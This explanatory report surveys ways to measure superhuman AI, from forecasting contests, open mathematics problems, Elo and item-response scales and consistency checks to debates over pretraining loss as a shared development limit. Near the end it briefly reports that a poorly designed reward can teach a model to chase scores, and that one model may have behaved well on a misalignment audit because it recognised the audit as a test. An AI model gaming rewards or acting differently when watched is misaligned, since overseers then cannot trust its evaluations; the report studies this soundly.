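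The forecasting platform Metaculus keeps its human baseline current by having ten professionals answer the same questions as AI systems in the same season. It combines each side's forecasts into one and scores the difference, with zero meaning that both did equally well. The team of AI systems trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

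Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance. So far, results from ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests support only the claim that they equal it. Based on the variation between questions in the spring contest, Metaculus would need roughly 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of one point.

Forecasting accuracy also has a limit, and nobody can determine what it is. If every question were about the toss of a fair coin, a perfect forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who knew nothing. Real questions involve an unknown amount of chance, so a score of 0.08 might be close to the best possible or still far from it.

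### Open mathematical problems

An open mathematical problem has no known answer for a model to memorise, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a formal solution. A correct solution is also one that people had not found, though for some problems they may not have tried very hard.

To allow for this, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. Results from that period include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found in November using the company's internal Claude models.

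Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, even though finding them might seem to suit a machine that can search through many cases.

The count is strong evidence of superhuman ability at solving open problems, because mathematicians had known about the most famous ones for decades. However, AI systems solved some of the problems alone and people solved others with heavy AI assistance, so the total is a better measure of what people and AI achieved together than of what AI can do alone.

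A count of successes is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions covered about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

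Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements did. Mistakes are harder to find in results without a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

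Open problems are much less useful for ranking systems. Each can be used only once, because later models may have been trained on the solution. A failure also reveals little, since the problem may be only slightly too hard for the model or may have no proof at all.

### Elo ratings

Contests between systems need no answer key, only a rule for deciding who won. Chess players have long used Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, to turn results into numbers. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the odds that the stronger player wins are 10^(*d*/400) to 1, ignoring draws:

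| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | about 3 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Ratings change when results differ from these expectations. Suppose a game can move a rating by up to 20 points. A player rated 400 points above the opponent is expected to score 10/11 of a win, so winning adds only 20 × (1 − 10/11), or about 2 points, while losing subtracts about 18.

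The Elo rating scale has no maximum. A program that beats the human champion in ten games out of 11 is rated 400 points higher. If a newer program beats the old one just as often, it is rated 800 points above the champion, even if nobody can tell from the games why it is better. That rating predicts that the newer program would beat the champion 100 times for every loss, which testers should check directly. In some games, player A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and a single rating for each player cannot represent this. The game itself can also limit what ratings measure, since no rating system can separate two players who both play perfectly.

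Ten-to-one odds don't mean that one player is ten times as good. If the same two players, 400 points apart, play best-of-three matches instead of single games, the stronger player wins 97.7% of the matches. Those are odds of 42 to 1, so a rating based on matches would put them about 650 points apart. The gap grows even though neither player has improved, because a longer contest leaves less to luck.

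### Item response models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tasks have no opponent, but a test question can play that role. The model "wins" if it answers correctly. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes a family of statistical models that connect answers like these to an ability nobody can observe directly. A common version is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *P* is the chance of a correct answer, *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recommends this approach because an ordinary average mixes up how able a model is with how hard its test was.

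The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI built the index because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so old and new models seldom have useful scores on the same test. Models that took both tests connect them. In this invented example, *a* is 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
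|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New model | not tested | 50% | 4 |

The middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its ability 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 4. The new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is also 4. This is 4 units above the old model, although the two never took the same test.

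On Epoch AI's real scale, which uses larger numbers, GPT-5 nano scored about 139 and GPT-5 mini about 142. GPT-5 nano solved 8% of a set of FrontierMath problems, and GPT-5 mini solved 19% of the same set. Benchmarks with a steep curve separate models sharply, but Epoch AI notes that they are likely to saturate quickly.

The index has no maximum because a harder benchmark can always extend it, but somebody has to make that benchmark. If every existing benchmark is too easy for the best two models, the index can't separate them any better than the benchmarks can. Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys also carry over into the index.

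The index's units depend on the formula used. The steps from 50% to 88% on the easy benchmark and from 12% to 50% on the hard one both count as 2 units only because the formula is a logistic curve. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in the same order, but make one step twice as large as the other. Progress that is linear on an index can be exponential on another scale, such as METR's time horizon. These scales therefore show which model is better more reliably than they show how much better it is.

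A high index doesn't by itself mean that a model is superhuman, either. To show that, researchers would have to give people the same benchmarks and place them on the scale, and a fair human baseline is difficult to make.

### Looking for contradictions

Contradictions between a model's answers can reveal errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. If the model also gives Argentina less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, because a team has to survive the group stage to win.

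A tester first chooses a way of relating questions so that their correct answers must follow a known rule. The tester then asks many sets of questions related in this way and looks for answers that break the rule.

Several consistency rules apply to chess. Rotating or mirroring the board should not change either player's chances in a position without pawns or castling, and neither should playing a forced move (the only legal one). Fluri and colleagues applied these rules to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions, and playing a forced move did so in 0.05% of 400,000 positions. In one case, the program's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move it had recommended was played.

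Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced these failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling, so a low rate on random positions may be misleadingly reassuring.

For forecasting, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 questions about events after 2024 and counted an answer as a strong violation if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

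| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over time | 42% | 16% |
| Forecasts for linked events obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

(Bayes' rule requires that the chance of A times the chance of B given A equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B.) A prompt that made GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite cut violations of the first rule to 3%, but violations of the rewording rule rose to 17%. Training a model to pass known checks might therefore leave it inconsistent in ways those checks don't cover.

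In the legal experiment, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, the model denied bail at first but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. These reversals show that something is wrong, without a legal expert having to decide who deserves bail.

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and sometimes we can calculate the minimum size of the error. For example, if a model puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, the total is 20 points too high, so at least one forecast is off by ten points or more, though we can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

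Passing consistency checks doesn't show that a system is superhuman. A program that rates every chess position as a draw never contradicts itself under Fluri and colleagues' rules, and neither does a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, but both are useless. Failing the checks doesn't rule out superhuman ability either, since Leela Chess Zero failed some of them and would still beat any person. The checks are most useful for finding mistakes in a system that other evidence has already shown to be very good.

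### Models that set and attack the questions

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, have designed a test for a time when people can no longer follow the best models' work. They call this the "post-comprehension regime", in which ordinary benchmarks stop measuring significant progress and at least one of four conditions holds:

1. People cannot reliably write questions that are hard for the best models.
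2. People cannot verify a proposed reference answer.
3. People cannot judge a complete solution.
4. People cannot tell a truly hard question from an ambiguous or faulty one.

The method works because an error can be easy to confirm even when the full solution is too long to check. Suppose a 50-page proof depends on the claim that all numbers of a certain kind are odd. If a critic produces an even number of that kind, a reader can confirm the mistake without understanding the rest of the proof.

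The test works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model may attack them. The question enters the test only if nobody shows that it is faulty and the author's answer survives every attack.
3. Another model answers the question. The author either accepts the answer or points out a specific error or a gap that makes it impossible to verify.
4. If there is an objection, the two models can debate it, and the remaining models act as judges. A unanimous verdict stands, and people decide the rest.

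The admission rule prevents a model from winning with a nonsensical question or one it can't answer. The human adjudicators decide only whether an objection is right, which is much less work than marking the solution. They all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They spent about 90 hours on the study. In the main experiment, the model judges agreed on more than 570 disputed answers, and the other 44 went to the human adjudicators.

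Marro and colleagues then calculate the chance that a model's answer survives as

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*β* − *θ*)))

where *β* is the strength of the model that answers and *θ* is the difficulty of the question. Nobody has to label the difficulty, because the calculation infers it from which models fail. The difficulty has two parts, the author's usual level and an adjustment for the particular question. A model whose strength exceeds the difficulty by 2.3 has ten-to-one odds of success, equivalent to a lead of 400 Elo points.

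The experiment used eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, and the other seven tried to answer it, which gave 2,464 pairings. Excluding faulty questions left 1,897 pairings, of which the answering model won 1,226 and the model that wrote the question won 671. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only eight areas, even with five attempts at each, while the four strongest models did so in all 44.

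DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished close together at the top. Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o came next, and GPT-3.5 was last. This order largely matched the models' results in three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Strengths calculated from some of the questions predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

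The ranking barely changed when a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators. That is encouraging, since people will be the weaker party if models keep improving. But the adjudicators had decided so few disputes that replacing them could hardly have changed the ranking. A separate comparison more convincingly suggests that a weaker judge can be reliable. GPT-5.4, which was stronger than all eight models, judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's own answers correct but agreed with 95% of its verdicts on other models' answers.

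Some wrong answers survived. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found contradictions in 160 of them, about 4%, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs was wrong. The rate was below 0.5% between any two of the four strongest models. But two models can agree because they share a mistake, and no critic would catch a mistake that every model shares.

The questions were also understandable to humans, and many resemble exercises from a graduate textbook. GPT-5.4 judged about 97% to 99% of the top four models' answers to be correct, so the test was too easy to separate those four, and it has not yet been tried under the conditions it was designed for. The admission rule may make this hard to avoid, because a model can submit only questions it can answer itself. If one model were far ahead, the others could not write questions hard enough to challenge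 it, and its own questions would measure only how far behind the others were.

### Which method suits which task?

No method works everywhere. The following choices are a judgement based on the experiments above:

| Domain | Most useful method | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Whether a true result is interesting |
| Mathematics without a formal version | Critics who point to specific errors | Errors that no critic notices |
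| Chess and similar games | Elo ratings | Mistakes on individual moves, which consistency checks can find |
| Programming | Automatic tests, plus critics who supply a failing case | Whether the code is easy to maintain |
| Forecasts for the next few months | Outcomes | Small leads, unless there are thousands of questions |
| Legal decisions | Consistency checks | Whether a consistent decision is right |
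| Long-term strategy | None works well | |
| Taste | None works well | |

Strategy is hard to score because a government or company can follow only one plan, and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced. Alexander argues that even a good forecaster may not help. Suppose someone asks whether the economy will be bad if a certain party wins the next election. The right answer may be yes because a bad economy helps that party win, even if its policies do no harm. Voters want to know the effect of the policies, which no event will ever settle. The Forecasting Research Institute also found about a year ago that AI models did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones.

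The institute is now trying a strategy game, Freeciv, in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, so they can measure what the decision caused and compare it with a model's prediction. This gives them a correct answer within the game, but it is much less clear that a system that understands cause and effect in Freeciv would also understand it in a trade war.

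The other methods catch only some bad strategies. A critic can point out that a plan spends the same money twice, but can't produce a counterexample to show that a gamble was unwise. A consistency check would catch a system that recommends a merger when asked one way and rejects it when asked another, but would miss one that wrongly recommends the merger every time.

Taste is hard to test because it is unclear what the right answer would be. People can compare poems in pairs and their votes can produce Elo ratings, but then the voters define what counts as good. Marro and colleagues warn against applying their method to creative writing, where a critic usually has no specific error to point to. Checking a judge for consistency would catch one who prefers poem A to B, B to C and C to A, but would miss one who always picks the longest poem. Testers could instead ask a system which of this year's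 novels people will still read in 2076, but they would have to wait 50 years for the answer, and the test would measure how well the system predicts other people's taste.

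## Can text-prediction loss serve as a common yardstick?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using log-loss to compare models from different companies and to help set shared limits on their development. Log-loss is the average penalty a model receives for giving the real next token a low probability. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his post of 22 November included loss figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

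### Why better prediction should bring new abilities

Language models are first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pachocki argues that later training methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. To predict text better, a model sometimes needs a new skill, such as working out a program's output from its code. Developers don't have to choose these skills in advance, so a model can acquire some they never aimed for.

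overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, which OpenAI measured on a fixed collection of its own data. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report, adds the abilities that Pachocki associates with each:

| Log-loss | Model | New abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
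| below 0.8 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | A later model | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last range, but does not know what they will be and admits that "we may not be testing for them today". If so, they could go unnoticed at first, even if the loss figures are visible.

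OpenAI matched these losses to abilities only after it had the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates from a few past cases and is little more than an expectation that something new will appear.

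### What a small fall can hide

The difference between 0.76 and 0.69 looks tiny. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. At 0.76 the figure is 47%, and at 0.69 it is 50%. (These are geometric means.)

A small drop in average loss can come from a large gain in ability. Suppose a model can predict 1% of the tokens in a collection of code only by working out what a program does. One improved version raises its probability for those tokens from 1/16 to 1/2 and does no better on the rest, so its average loss falls by 0.01 × ln 8, or about 0.02. Another version learns nothing about what programs do but raises its probability for every token by a fiftieth, for example from 40% to 40.8%. Its average loss also falls by about 0.02. Nobody could tell from the average loss alone which version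 had gained the important ability.

A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct predictions either. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens each time. One model picks the right one 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80%, so its loss is 0.50. Another picks the right one 90% of the time but always gives its choice 99.9%. Its loss is 0.69, because each of its rare mistakes adds so much to the total. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examines this problem mathematically and finds that a more confident model has a lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

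Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, as Pachocki acknowledges. Some tokens, such as a programmer's arbitrary name for a variable, are unpredictable for any model. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's data were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 15%. According to 杨, Pachocki expects small falls close to the limit to bring very large gains in intelligence.

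### Comparing models that split text differently

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post and charts, gives a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761. The lower figure does not put Anthropic ahead, because each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

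Even on the same text, the loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose the next word is "hayloft". Model A has a single token for it, while model B needs two:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | hayloft | hay, loft |
| Probabilities | 1/16 | 1/8, then 1/2 |
| Total loss | 4 bits | 3 + 1 = 4 bits |
| Loss per token | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Loss per character, counting the space before the word | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

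Both models gave the whole word a probability of 1/16, so they predicted it equally well. Model B's loss per token is half as high only because the same total loss is spread over two tokens.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and the last row of the table shows one way.

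The companies would also have to test their models on the same text, which must not appear in any of the models' training data. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* for models whose weights anyone can download. He collected web pages, code and other text newer than any of the models' training data, and calculated losses that do not depend on the tokenizer. Outsiders can't do the same with OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models unless the companies give them access.

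### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI's losses are much easier to compare with one another than with Anthropic's. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

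Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to training resources, each further reduction in loss tends to require more resources than the last, so a slowdown would have been less surprising. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the figures as confirmation that pretraining has not levelled off.

The exact speed-up is uncertain. According to 机器之心, METR gives a range of about four to ten times and cautions that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, did not speed up as much. A 0.1 fall in loss therefore doesn't always correspond to the same gain in benchmark scores. The faster trend line also covers less than a year of models.

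Mowshowitz reports two further doubts. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress between those two models. The fall in loss before 2026 would then look slower than it was, and the later speed-up larger. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

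Ord also objects that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. This is less worrying because Ivanov's main estimate changed little with the type of text. But he tested open-weight models, whose developers may have changed their training data less than OpenAI did.

OpenAI's internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months if losses keep falling at the 2026 rate, or in nearly a year and a half at the earlier rate.

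### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. These are the losses and the scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them from Anthropic's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
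| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit based only on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

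Pachocki partly allows for this in his post, noting that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's loss. If later training mostly brings out abilities gained in pretraining, GPT-4o and o3 may have started with similar potential, and OpenAI brought out more of it in o3. On that view, loss measures a model's potential, while benchmarks measure how much of it developers have brought out so far. But large-scale reinforcement learning can also teach a model new abilities, and the table can't separate the two effects.

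Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on better text prediction.

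If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. A cap might also change the figure, because developers would put more effort into everything it did not restrict.

### What a limit would encourage

A measure can work well for research but badly as a limit, because a limit gives developers a reason to make their models look less able than they are. Kaplan argues that a developer could do this to text-prediction loss with little harm to its business. It could change how it winds down pretraining, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. Either could raise the loss without making the finished product worse, and customers do not pay for a low loss. By contrast, to get a low score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

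In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text that contains one, because it gives the right token a probability of zero, but it could be brilliant at everything else. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer sabotages it. As long as no limit exists, developers have little reason to do so.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, Kaplan compares four models that entered the later stages of training together. Those with stronger pretraining behaved better on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour,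 where lower scores are better: Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise the audit as a test, which may be why it behaved well. Stronger pretraining also leaves people less reasoning to monitor, because models with a lower loss can do more without writing it out. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished models and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

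### Using loss to look for superhuman ability

Text-prediction loss can keep falling past the human level, so nobody has to write a harder test whenever models improve. It also doesn't depend on an expert's answer key, in which a mistake can hide a model's ability by making a better answer count as wrong. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, when a model may still do badly on benchmarks. A sharp fall in loss is therefore a good reason to search a model for new abilities, although it doesn't show where to look.

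Nobody appears to have measured how well people do on OpenAI's scale. The test code is private, so outsiders cannot run the experiment. The people who lost to language models at guessing tokens were reading ordinary web pages. OpenAI could ask its programmers to guess tokens in files they had never seen, though they would know the company's coding habits, an advantage the earlier participants did not have.

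A human score would be of limited use, since GPT-2 predicted text better than people but still wrote badly. A model that beat people on OpenAI's scale would be superhuman at predicting OpenAI's code, but researchers would still have to test its other abilities separately.

Researchers can use text prediction to test a particular ability if they choose the text for that purpose. BrainBench, for example, uses pairs of real and altered neuroscience abstracts. Similar pairs would work in other fields where a small edit can make a true finding false, but researchers have to think of an ability before they can write pairs that test it.
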